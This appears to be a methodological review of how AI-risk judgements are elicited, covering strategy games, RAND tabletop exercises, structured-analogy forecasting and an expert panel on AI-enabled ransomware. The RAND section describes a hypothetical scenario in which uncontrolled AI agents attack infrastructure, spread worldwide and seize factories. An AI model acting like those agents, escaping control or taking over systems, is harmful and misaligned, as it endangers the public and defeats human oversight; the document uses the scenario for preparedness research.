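Some patterns in the games probably came from the players rather than the rules. The Chinese government and the Chinese company began as separate teams, and nobody told them to cooperate, but their players tended to sit at the same table and plan their moves together for most of the session. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, though the rules didn't assign anyone that role. The facilitators add that this could reflect the players' personal views, or a cynical attempt to gain diplomatic influence. We can learn something about the players from these patterns, but it is less clear what we can learn about real companies such as Tencent.

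### Who was playing

Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and many were already interested in AI strategy or AI risk, so the players were not a representative sample. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK, seven in the United States and eight entirely online. The only game in Asia was in Singapore. All five conference games were at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to take AI risk seriously. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the players overall as younger, better educated and wealthier than average.

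They also argue that the players' knowledge made the games more realistic. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen more than half were training to. In total, 39 of the 43 games had at least a couple of such people. Someone who works in AI governance will certainly avoid some silly moves, but hardly any of these players can have run a country or a large technology company. Those who have read the same books about AI races may also act out what they have read. Experiments are needed to test whether role-players' choices predict real decisions.

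The findings about China are the most vulnerable to this problem. The facilitators report that Chinese government teams acted more consistently than American ones, were more predictable and took safety at least as seriously. They also say that many players, mostly from the United States and Europe, felt more comfortable playing Western roles than Chinese ones, and that it was unclear whether greater confidence meant greater accuracy. So the findings describe how a mostly Western group of players interested in AI safety imagined the Chinese government.

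The election finding has a related weakness. Players portrayed new Republican presidents in very different ways, and the facilitators observed that even American players were bad at switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The facilitators take this variety as further evidence that US political stability matters for AI risk. A simpler explanation is that the players were guessing how such a president would behave.

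### How the facilitators changed their minds

The answers to the third question fell into eight clusters. Besides fearing military conflict more, the facilitators became more willing to accept a Chinese "win" in an AI race, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states. This conclusion was uncomfortable for them because they call themselves strongly committed to Western values. But they reason that losing a race and keeping your institutions is far better than a global catastrophe. They now think such agreements are often necessary for a good outcome, though they admit that nobody knows how to keep the winner from abandoning one.

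The facilitators also came to think that giving companies and governments better information, or lobbying them, would not be enough unless their incentives also changed. They say that running the games made the uncertainty about AI more vivid to them, and that they swing between optimism and pessimism.

A change of mind that goes against a person's sympathies deserves some attention, just as Klein's elicitors gained credibility because the commanders' answers surprised them. But there is no record of what the three facilitators believed in 2020, so each had to remember his earlier opinion as well as explain why it changed. ChatGPT also came out in the middle of the period, and all three worked on AI professionally, so influences other than the game could have changed their views. They acknowledge that their views on the possibility of extremely rapid progress may come from the game or from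 their other research.

Another reason for caution is that the facilitators had more exposure than anyone to a game whose designers wanted extreme outcomes to feel plausible. Someone who has watched a dozen imaginary wars over AI will find such a war easy to picture, and may therefore think it more likely than it is. The facilitators may have learned something true about races, or repeated exposure to the game may have made extreme outcomes seem more plausible to them, and their own account isn't enough to tell which.

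### Designers, witnesses and authors

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about most of these problems. The three facilitators helped create the game, ran it, supplied the recollections, sorted them and wrote up the results. They acknowledge that this could bias their account at several stages, intentionally or not. They were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they had recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. They received a fixed fee for games with paying clients, although about half the games were unpaid and they often waived the fee for others.

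Over four years, the facilitators had also passed on lessons to one another after games and made small changes to the materials. This was good for the game, but, as they acknowledge, it means their reflections are not independent. The private lists at the start of the elicitation could stop one facilitator from copying another that day, but could not remove the influence of those earlier conversations.

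The project had once used a partial remedy. Avin and colleagues describe how players in the freeform games held a debrief immediately afterwards and recorded any disagreements with how the facilitator had resolved their actions, in order to challenge the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. Such records would have been well suited to the later elicitation, because they come from people who saw the same events and had reasons to object. But Saeri gave the facilitators only materials drawn from their own forms, and the results include no objections from players.

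### What outsiders could check

When the team designed the technology tree in 2019 and 2020, they deliberately made progress faster than they expected, partly to surprise the players and partly to keep world politics recognisable throughout the story. By 2024 they thought this exaggerated pace had turned out closer to reality than their own estimates. This is their own judgement, without a list of dated predictions to compare with what happened. The pace was also an assumption built into the game, so its accuracy is little evidence of whether players behave like governments.

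The facilitators also acknowledge that the game missed some developments. Its companies are large ones such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but start-ups, which appeared in the game only as occasional shocks, produced many of the leading systems. The game also had little room for companies that release their models openly, such as Mistral and Meta. If more companies can reach the frontier than the game allows, its lessons from four teams bargaining around a table may overstate the prospects for coordination, or may apply to a different situation.

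The facilitators' impressions of the players can also be tested. They believe that the game can change people's beliefs about AI substantially and that it teaches them humility about strategy, but they present this only as an impression formed during games and straight afterwards. A separate study was meant to measure the effect properly, using surveys and interviews. In the preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues named it as forthcoming work by Lara Mani and others, but in the journal version they say only that it will appear in due course. CSER says that it surveyed players before and after games and that papers would follow shortly. The study does not seem to have come out yet. When it does, it could show whether players changed their minds, but not whether they changed them in the right direction.

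The facilitators would like other teams to build and run their own games about AI, with different kinds of players in other parts of the world, and to compare the lessons about races and cooperation. The charity that now manages Intelligence Rising has moved on to at least one new game, Science 2030. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* describes it as a simulation about AI in scientific research, which the charity presented with Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Science 2030 covers a different subject, so it can't serve as a repeat of the 43 games.

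A check that takes less work could start with existing material. Two analysts who had never played could separately sort the facilitators' original bullet points and count how often each of the eleven themes was prominent in the 17 forms. The facilitators could then review the remaining games one at a time, as Klein's elicitors did with fires, and mark which endings they remembered.

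## RAND's exercises on AI crises

RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, has a notetaker at each of its "Day After AGI" exercises, so its analysts rely much less on memory than the facilitators of Intelligence Rising did. These tabletop exercises are discussion-based simulations in which people play decision-makers in an invented scenario. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

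RAND used the "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to computer attacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise about an imaginary conflict with Iran, which RAND researchers ran six times in the first half of 1995, refining their ideas with each run. The AGI series is much larger. Richard Girven, one of the researchers behind it, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and *"Day After" AGI Games* now gives a total in the hundreds.

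"The goal is not prediction but preparedness," Girven writes. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that the effects of AGI could be very large but are hard to foresee. They therefore expect the US government to make policy mostly in response to crises, and they want to find out beforehand what officials would need in one. Robot Insurgency was set in late 2025 or early 2026, and nothing like it happened then, but this doesn't count against the findings because an exercise with this aim can be useful even if its scenario never happens. Girven also calls the runs a "growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI policy. How well they serve that purpose depends on how RAND draws findings from the discussions.

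### Two hours, two turns

A session lasts two hours, needs no preparation and has ten to sixteen participants. RAND ran one exercise, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025. Its participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. The facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Participants represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

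In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the government can't tell who is responsible. The participants ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and agree on advice for the president.

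The second turn takes place a week later. The committee learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. The participants discuss what to do now, and the facilitator asks them to review their earlier advice. In some runs they also "backcast", or work out what could have prevented or softened the crisis.

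RAND writes both turns in advance, so the facilitator rolls no dice and makes few rulings. This removes one source of bias that affected Intelligence Rising, and each group reacts to nearly the same facts. The drawback is that participants never find out whether their advice would have worked.

### From discussion to recommendations

The notetaker records the issues participants are trying to resolve, the capabilities they wish they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they think somebody should have written beforehand. The notetaker also records needs that the discussion implies but participants never state. Afterwards, RAND analysts who watched the session review the notes and pick out the issues that the group's decisions depended on. They compare the runs of the same scenario and publish an after-action report, which describes the exercises and their lessons.

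Robot Insurgency produced a list of seven issues the government could investigate now, and seven capabilities and five playbooks it could develop.

Smith and colleagues usually state how many of the four groups raised a point, which is more informative than the "often" and "usually" used in the Intelligence Rising findings. All four groups wanted a way to shut down infected machines selectively. Two discussed how the public would react, and participants in both disagreed about what civilians should do. Some thought people might have to destroy dangerous robots themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. Only one group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks needed for any coordinated response.

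Smith and colleagues list secure communications alongside the capabilities that every group wanted. This is reasonable for preparedness, because an idea can be good even if only one group suggests it, and readers can judge it for themselves. The number of groups that suggested an idea would matter much more if the claim were about how real officials will behave.

However, RAND weakened the comparison between runs by making small changes to the scenario and the staff options as it went along, to "sharpen the discussion". Smith and colleagues don't list these changes. If an early group argued productively about an issue and RAND then made that issue more prominent, later groups would be more likely to raise it too.

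### Who took part

| Participants | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 | Exercise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 places went to people with a government background, and 11 of those were in the fourth exercise. The third group had one current or former official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior, so it had almost no experience of the job it was simulating. Smith and colleagues include this group when they write about what participants "in all exercises" wanted.

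RAND first invited people whose current or most recent government office dealt with AI policy. It then added officials from agencies that AGI might affect and people recommended by invitees or by RAND's own experts. This is a sensible way to recruit participants, but it risks producing a panel whose members already think alike, a problem Bojke and colleagues describe.

The officials' experience is also more relevant to some findings than to others. A former deputy secretary who said that the government would struggle to switch off a particular kind of machine nationwide would be drawing on experience of how a Principals Committee works and how long it takes to get agencies and companies to cooperate. Nobody in the room had dealt with a rogue AI agent, so their remarks about its motives or how to negotiate with it are informed guesses. Smith and colleagues attribute both kinds of statement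 to "participants", so readers can't tell whether a point came from a former deputy secretary or a junior analyst.

### The need to know who attacked

The first takeaway from Robot Insurgency is that the United States needs to be able to identify quickly who is behind an attack, which is called attribution in computer security. The designers made attribution part of the exercise from the first turn, when they withheld the attacker's identity and asked participants to consider who was responsible.

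All four groups discussed at length who or what was behind the attack. If China had launched it, participants said, it was an act of war, and the United States would have to respond forcefully and deter any Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. If the culprit was a rogue AI agent, the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks. The government could not mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so the committee had to know which case it was facing.

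The analysts recorded this as the first key issue and derived from it a needed capability, the rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks. Under that capability they listed two more specific needs, tracing an AI agent to its origin or owner and telling an accident from a deliberate attack. Participants in every exercise suggested that the government invest in attribution.

The scenario guaranteed part of this finding. Participants heard about a deadly attack, weren't told who was behind it and were then asked who was, so they were bound to discuss that question and wish they knew the answer. All four groups could be expected to do so, and the same result from forty groups would add little evidence.

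The scenario left open whether the attacker's identity would change the committee's advice. Participants listed first steps that would be the same whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The attacker's identity mattered mainly for foreign policy, especially how to treat China. This finding is more specific and more useful than the headline one, although a careful analyst could probably have reached it without an exercise.

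The exercises also can't show that attribution should come first. Participants had no budget, so they never had to choose between faster attribution and, for example, backup systems for hospitals. By the second turn they knew who the attacker was, but many still thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. That gives some reason to doubt that attribution should come first, although knowing a week earlier might have made a difference.

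Smith and colleagues say they may let participants in future runs analyse and attribute the attack quickly. If those groups made much the same recommendations as the groups that had to guess, the case for investing in attribution would be weaker. The comparison would be close to an experiment, especially if RAND randomly assigned similar groups to the two versions.

### The other scenarios

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. A US company then says it has already built AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic.

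RAND also ran exercises in this format with German, Dutch and French officials, one session per country, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of their country's Cabinet. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government has funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, an equally capable model with few safeguards appears. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

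In each case, the participants asked for much the same thing that the scenario had deprived them of:

| Scenario | Problem built into it | What participants asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Nobody knows who attacked | Rapid attribution |
| Two Moonshots | Nobody has verified the claims about AGI | The ability to check technical claims about AI |
| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus has caused a pandemic | Biological surveillance and early warning |
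| FlowGPT | The government has only the developer's own risk assessment | Independent capacity to evaluate AI models |

These requests may all be good advice. But RAND plans to look for needs that recur across scenarios, and some needs will recur because the designers like to build crises around missing information.

Other findings depend less on the script. Everyone in Two Moonshots received the same briefing, so their disagreements about what to do must have come from what they already believed. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were prepared to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. If real committees are similar, their advice in an AI crisis will depend heavily on who is in office.

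In the European sessions, Shamir and colleagues found that, without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, officials spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. A notetaker can observe this behaviour, which the officials might not remember afterwards or want to admit.

### What changed in 2026

The Viral Uplift and European exercises followed the same basic procedure, including the search for issues and capabilities, and the European exercises again had two turns. The European groups were made up of senior officials only, which avoids the problem of junior analysts standing in for ministers. However, those sessions were also meant to teach. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, to help officials engage with the risks described in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Officials who have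 just been taught about a risk may give it more weight than they would in their normal work.

The larger change was to use the exercises alongside other sources. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) asked how businesses and civil society could help manage AI risks. They combined five exercises with a literature review and interviews with practitioners. Interviewees can describe what insurers or unions already do, which an invented crisis cannot show. A conclusion supported by both interviews and exercises is less likely to be a product of the scenario, provided the questions in each did not rest on the same assumptions.

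RAND has also begun to combine results from multiple games. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers. With 26 games, one unusual group can no longer shape the findings, but both scenarios were about AI disrupting the economy. The players' agreement is evidence that they found mass unemployment plausible and thought the government unprepared for it, but it provides very little evidence about whether mass unemployment will happen.

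In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticises AI companies' own rehearsals for a catastrophic cyberattack and the news coverage of them. He argues that people come to treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat, on the grounds that serious people are worried enough to rehearse it. He is not writing about RAND, whose researchers are open about how uncertain these risks are. But a policymaker could make the same mistake on hearing that senior officials in four exercises could not stop a rogue AI. The officials failed partly because the designers had already let the AI spread around the world in the scenario.

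### What notes can and cannot fix

Notes made at the time largely solve the problem of forgetting, which weakened the accounts of both the fire commanders and the Intelligence Rising facilitators. They also protect against later reinterpretation, which matters most in Robot Insurgency between the two turns. Once participants know that an AI agent was responsible, some may feel that they suspected it all along, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The notes from the first turn record what the group said before it knew.

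The notes are still selective, though. A notetaker listening for missing capabilities will tend to find them, and has to judge on the spot what a discussion "implies". The analysts select again when they decide which issues the decisions depended on. They work for the organisation that designed the scenario, and they watched the sessions, so their memories can influence how they read the notes. Smith and colleagues don't publish the notes or report having a second analyst sort them independently. A recording would allow an independent check, although current officials might speak less freely if they knew about it.

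These exercises go straight to group discussion, without the private answers that most elicitation protocols begin with, so notetakers cannot record views that participants keep to themselves. In the first two exercises, former principals sat with junior analysts, who may well have deferred to them. If the first senior person to speak suspected China, the notes would show a group worried about China, and nobody could tell how many members had thought so before the discussion.

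RAND could address this in about two minutes per turn. After the briefing, each participant would write down who was probably responsible, how confident they were and what they would advise the president to do. Analysts could then test the main claim of the Robot Insurgency report by checking whether participants who suspected different attackers gave different advice.

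## Forecasts built from experts' recalled analogies

Nobody can score the advice RAND's participants gave, because the crises never happened. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked experts about real disputes and compared their forecasts with what the parties had decided. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) tested a method in which experts supply past cases and a fixed rule turns those cases into a forecast. The journal version (Green and Armstrong, 2007) has the same main results.

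Green and Armstrong suspect that people who forecast by analogy look for one case that supports their view and then stop. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on a comparison with Milford Haven, a British oil port that had not been operating long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

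A more thorough search can greatly change a forecast. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once asked his team, which was designing a school curriculum, how long its proposal would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member who had worked on many curricula to think of similar teams. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The man had known about these cases when he made his first estimate, but hadn't used them.

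### From three analogies to a forecast

An administrator writes a short description of the target conflict, with advice from neutral experts or from experts with opposing biases, and lists the possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong suggest recruiting at least five experts. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, lists how each case resembles and differs from the target, and rates its similarity from 0 to 10. For each case, the expert also picks the listed outcome closest to what happened. The administrator then uses the outcome picked for each expert's highest-rated case as that expert's forecast.

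One of the conflicts in the study was a pay dispute at a hospital company. The nurses wanted 7% for one year, and the company offered 5% for two. The possible outcomes were that the nurses got their demand, that they accepted the offer, or that the two sides compromised. Suppose a union official recalls three disputes (the cases and ratings here are invented):

| Analogy | Similarity | Closest outcome |
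|---|---|---|
| Teachers' pay dispute | 8 | Compromise |
| Bus drivers' strike | 5 | Demand met |
| Hospital cleaners' strike | 4 | Demand met |

The teachers' dispute has the highest rating, so the forecast is a compromise. Counting the cases would instead predict that the nurses got their demand, by two to one, and adding up the ratings would predict the same, by nine to eight. Green and Armstrong chose their rule before testing its accuracy. They later tried four rules that used all 210 of the experts' analogies, and each was right 39% or 40% of the time, compared with 46% for the original rule.

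### Eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong recruited experts by emailing lists of specialists in conflict, forecasting, industrial relations, marketing and international politics. Only about 1% replied, which gave them 66 participants. They did not assign people to methods at random, and many of their later emails asked only for analogies, because few people had volunteered for the longer task. They collected 97 forecasts based on analogies and 106 from unaided judgement. Of the unaided forecasts, 44 came from experts who had tried to think of analogies and found none.

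The descriptions were at most two pages long, and most used invented names. Green and Armstrong discarded eight responses from experts who recognised the conflict. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets. Its last column is for simulated interaction, a form of role-play that Green tested on the same conflicts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
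|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a phone company | 25 | 0 (8) | 8 (12) | 40 (10) |
| Artists' sit-in at a museum | 17 | 10 (20) | 27 (11) | 29 (14) |
| American football players' pay demand | 25 | 18 (11) | 57 (14) | 60 (10) |
| Employee's complaint about her grading | 25 | 31 (13) | 36 (14) | 60 (10) |
| Manufacturer's investment in new plants | 33 | 36 (14) | 38 (8) | 59 (17) |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 38 (17) | 50 (12) | 75 (12) |
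| Iraq and Syria's dispute over river water | 33 | 50 (8) | 92 (12) | 90 (10) |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 (15) | 57 (14) | 82 (22) |
| Average of the eight | 28 | 32 (106) | 46 (97) | 62 (105) |

Unaided experts did barely better than picking outcomes at random. Experts using structured analogies did better than unaided experts on seven of the eight conflicts, and Green and Armstrong calculate a 4% probability that a difference this large would arise by chance. But much of the gain comes from the football and water disputes. Excluding those two, average accuracy is 36% with structured analogies and 31% for unaided experts.

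### Experience, confidence and the 60% result

*Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (INFORMS, 2007), a press release from a professional society for operations research, summarises a companion study by the same two researchers. Experts were right 32% of the time, and undergraduates who read the same descriptions did almost as well, at 29%. Experts with less than five years' experience were right 36% of the time, compared with 29% for those with more.

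The researchers also measured confidence by asking the experts how likely they were to change their forecast if they spent more time on it. The 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time, and the 35 low-confidence ones 41%. With so few forecasts the gap could be luck, but a policymaker who listened to the most confident experts would not have gotten more accurate forecasts.

Years of experience did not help the experts who used analogies either. Their accuracy seemed to depend on how many cases they could recall and how they knew about them. Experts who thought of one analogy were right 38% of the time, hardly better than the 34% for those who looked for analogies and found none. Those who thought of two or more were right 56% of the time. Forecasts were also more accurate when the analogy came from the expert's own life or that of someone close, such as a spouse (49%), than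 when the expert knew of it second-hand (37%). Experts who had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time.

That last figure comes from just 23 forecasts, about three per conflict. It is an average across the conflicts, so one different answer in a conflict with only two such forecasts would move it by six points.

It is also unclear why a second analogy should help, since the rule normally uses only the top-rated one. Searching further may turn up a closer match, and if so, an elicitor can improve forecasts by asking for more cases. But people who can name several cases may simply know more or have taken more trouble over the task, and the elicitor would then have to recruit more knowledgeable or careful experts.

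There is better evidence for using a rule, rather than the experts' judgment, to turn the analogies into a forecast. After listing their analogies, the experts also made their own predictions, and 42% of these were right, compared with 46% for the rule. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted the analogies that the same expert had just listed. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the rule, applied to the same analogies, was right 45% of the time.

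However, nobody checked the experts' recollections. In a sample questionnaire about the phone company, an expert with over 20 years' experience named a bank takeover, known firsthand, as the closest analogy. The expert's whole comparison was "Issue same, industry different". Klein's elicitors would have spent two hours on that takeover. Green and Armstrong suggest that checking the facts of well-documented analogies might improve accuracy, but they did not try it.

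### When role-players make the decision

In simulated interaction, people play the parties to a conflict and negotiate, and their decision is the forecast. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared these forecasts with those of game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically. Some commentators thought the conflicts might not have suited game theory, so Green added three more of a kind that game theorists had chosen to analyse. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) reports the combined results for the eight conflicts in the table.

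The role-players were university students, and their decisions matched the real ones 62% of the time. The game theorists were right 31% of the time, the same as students who just read the descriptions and guessed. When Green combined the role-players' decisions for each conflict, he got the right answer for seven of the eight. He had asked 77 academics, students, managers and others to estimate each method's accuracy, and their median guesses put game theorists ahead of role-play, 50% to 40%.

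One plausible reason is that the parties to a conflict react to each other many times, and a person working alone has to imagine every reaction, while role-players produce them. In New Zealand, executives of the power company Contact Energy acted out a new electricity market before it opened. The players behaved so differently from how the executives expected competitors to behave that the company ignored the result. A manager later told Green that events had matched the exercise and that ignoring it had been costly, though this is one person's recollection.

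The results weaken one common objection to games about AI, that the players have never held the jobs they are playing, because Green's students had never run a football league or governed Syria either.

Green's role-plays don't show that AI games can predict the course of an AI race. Each role-play covered one decision, with a few possible outcomes, in a dispute described from the historical record. An AI game may involve many successive decisions over an invented decade. If a forecast had an independent 62% chance of getting each of five decisions right, it would get all five right only about 9% of the time (0.62⁵).

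The interaction between the parties matters too. RAND's participants all sit on the same committee, and the other side's moves are scripted in advance, so these exercises lack the interaction that probably made the role-plays accurate. Teams in Intelligence Rising do react to each other, but they play for points, and the published findings come mostly from facilitators' impressions, whereas Green counted the decisions of at least ten separate groups for each conflict.

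### Objections and later tests

Green and Armstrong acknowledge that eight conflicts is a small sample. Three were disputes between employees and employers, and only one was between states. An analyst forecasting how governments will behave over AI therefore has a single relevant case, and structured analogies happened to do very well on it.

Disguising the conflicts also meant that someone who had spent years studying Iraq and Syria could not use that knowledge on "Midistan" and "Deltaland". The 32% therefore measures how well experts judge a two-page summary about unnamed parties. Specialists might do better with the real names, but using those names would have risked experts remembering the outcome.

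The two researchers were also testing their own method. They chose the conflicts, the lists of outcomes and the rule, although five other people judged which outcome matched the real one. In the tests of simulated interaction, three of the first conflicts came from Armstrong's earlier research on role-play, so Green had some reason to expect role-play to work on them. The three he added later are a fairer test, and the role-players scored 63% on those.

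Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues later tested a simpler version of structured analogies, in which the experts make the final forecast themselves. For *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), they asked 55 experts about two government programmes in an EU country. One paid students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other taught parents about internet safety. The experts had to predict figures such as the percentage of eligible students who would buy a laptop. Compared with unaided judgement, analogies reduced the error by 8.4%, a two-round Delphi study by 27% and a face-to-face group by 54.4%.

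The gain from analogies was small and uneven. Among the more expert participants, those who used analogies were less accurate on both laptop questions than those who used unaided judgement. Their estimates of how many weeks it would take for half the students to join were off by an average of 5.1 weeks, compared with 1.9 for unaided judgement. Each group had only eight or nine people.

The success of the face-to-face group conflicts with Green and Armstrong's finding that experts who discussed their analogies with colleagues were no more accurate. But there was only one such group, its five members all had high expertise, and at the meeting each member listed and rated analogies alone before the discussion. Nikolopoulos and colleagues can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of who took part.

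Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami ran a similar test in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, using business students and a disguised European space mission. The students forecast what share of its scientific objectives the mission would achieve by choosing one of five ranges, so chance would give 20% correct answers. Working alone and unaided, 23% of the students were right. With analogies, 27% were right, and after group discussion, 57% of the groups were right.

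This is weak evidence for either method. The same students used all three methods in the same order over about a week, so they may have improved because they had more time to think. The groups also had laptops and internet access, so they could have looked up the outcome of the mission, which had already taken place. The reported figure of 57.14% corresponds to four groups out of seven, but Litsiou and colleagues say there were eight.

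Both later studies left out the rule, the part of the original method that had outperformed the experts' own conclusions, so they neither confirm nor refute the 46% figure.

### Which analogies does an AI race have?

This method needs a particular decision with a short list of outcomes, such as whether two leading AI companies would both delay their next models if a government requested it. A question like "How will the AI race end?" is too broad for it.

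Experts could easily recall famous precedents, but these suggest different outcomes. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in certain gene-splicing experiments, and researchers largely observed it until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the next year. In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. An expert who thinks of AI mainly as a field of research will probably rate the first case higher, and one who thinks of it as a source of military power will prefer the second. The rule then turns that rating directly into a forecast. Writing the ratings down at least lets readers see where the experts disagree, though not who is right.

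Most experts would also know these cases only from reading, and in Green and Armstrong's test, second-hand analogies produced less accurate forecasts than analogies from direct experience. If ten experts all name the nuclear test moratorium, the administrator still has only one case.

People with direct experience would include arms-control negotiators, officials who have enforced export controls, and drug company managers who held back a product while a competitor went ahead. Each has experienced one part of the problem. The facilitator of an AI strategy game has watched dozens of simulated races from beginning to end, but none of these studies tested whether an analogy from a game is as useful as one from real life.

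The closest analogies to a future decision about releasing an AI model are probably earlier release decisions. People who took part in several of these would most resemble the group that scored 60%. Most of them work or used to work for the companies whose behaviour they would help forecast, and they may not be free to describe what happened.

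## Security experts' estimates of AI-enabled cyber risk

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's data and demand payment to release it. The nine cybersecurity experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimated how much more damage these attacks would do each year if criminals used AI systems of various abilities, including some beyond anything available at the time. This was harder than the task given to Green and Armstrong's experts, who forecast how a dispute would end by picking from a short list of outcomes.

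SaferAI, a research organisation, led the study and published it in December 2025. The team modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, but suitable experts were scarce and the work was demanding, so the human panel covered only one. In that model, a professional group of about ten criminals attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees.

### The IDEA protocol

The panel followed IDEA, a protocol that grew out of Australian work on biosecurity. Researchers later refined it in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe four steps:

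1. Investigate: each expert studies the questions, clears up what they mean and answers them alone.
2. Discuss: the elicitor shows everyone's answers under code names, and the experts question each other's reasons and evidence.
3. Estimate: each expert answers again, alone, and is free to keep the first answer.
4. Aggregate: analysts combine the second answers by calculation.

Experts use the discussion to share evidence and expose misunderstandings, and they don't have to agree at the end. In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, that expert and two others changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The discussion removed most of the error, although taking the median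 of the first answers would have done so too.

For each quantity, the elicitor asks, in order, for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the two limits. Starting with the limits makes experts think about what could produce an extreme value before they settle on a best guess. The confidence must be between 50% and 100%, because a lower figure would mean that the true value is probably outside the range, and experts rarely mean that.

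One expert may give a range with 60% confidence and another with 90%, so the analysts have to convert the ranges before anyone can compare them. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lower and upper limits, C is the stated confidence and S is the level the analysts want, then

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C.

Suppose an expert's best guess is 30, and they are 60% confident that the true value lies between 20 and 50. To convert this to an 80% range, the analysts multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60. The lower distance grows from 10 to 13.3 and the upper from 20 to 26.7, which gives a range of about 17 to 57.

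This method is rough. If an expert gave a best guess of 80% and an upper limit of 95%, with 50% confidence in the range, the upper limit would convert to 104%, which the analysts would have to cut to 100%. Hemming and colleagues use the converted ranges mainly as a basis for discussion, and experts can correct them in the second round. Hemming and colleagues also cite research in which experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and left the conversion to the analysts.

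### Fifty estimates from each expert

SaferAI's team invited 43 people with a track record in cybersecurity or in similar studies, and nine accepted. The team calls them a convenience sample, meaning a sample of whoever was available. Experts who agree to spend weeks estimating AI risk may well be more worried about it than those who decline, and the study's design doesn't correct for that.

The ransomware model has ten risk factors: the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each group attempts in a year, the chance of success at each of six steps, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. For each factor, the experts considered AI systems at five levels of ability. The team defined each level by a task from one of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of security problems for testing AI. In effect, the experts estimated what each factor's value would be if criminals had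 an AI system that could reliably solve that task but usually failed at anything harder.

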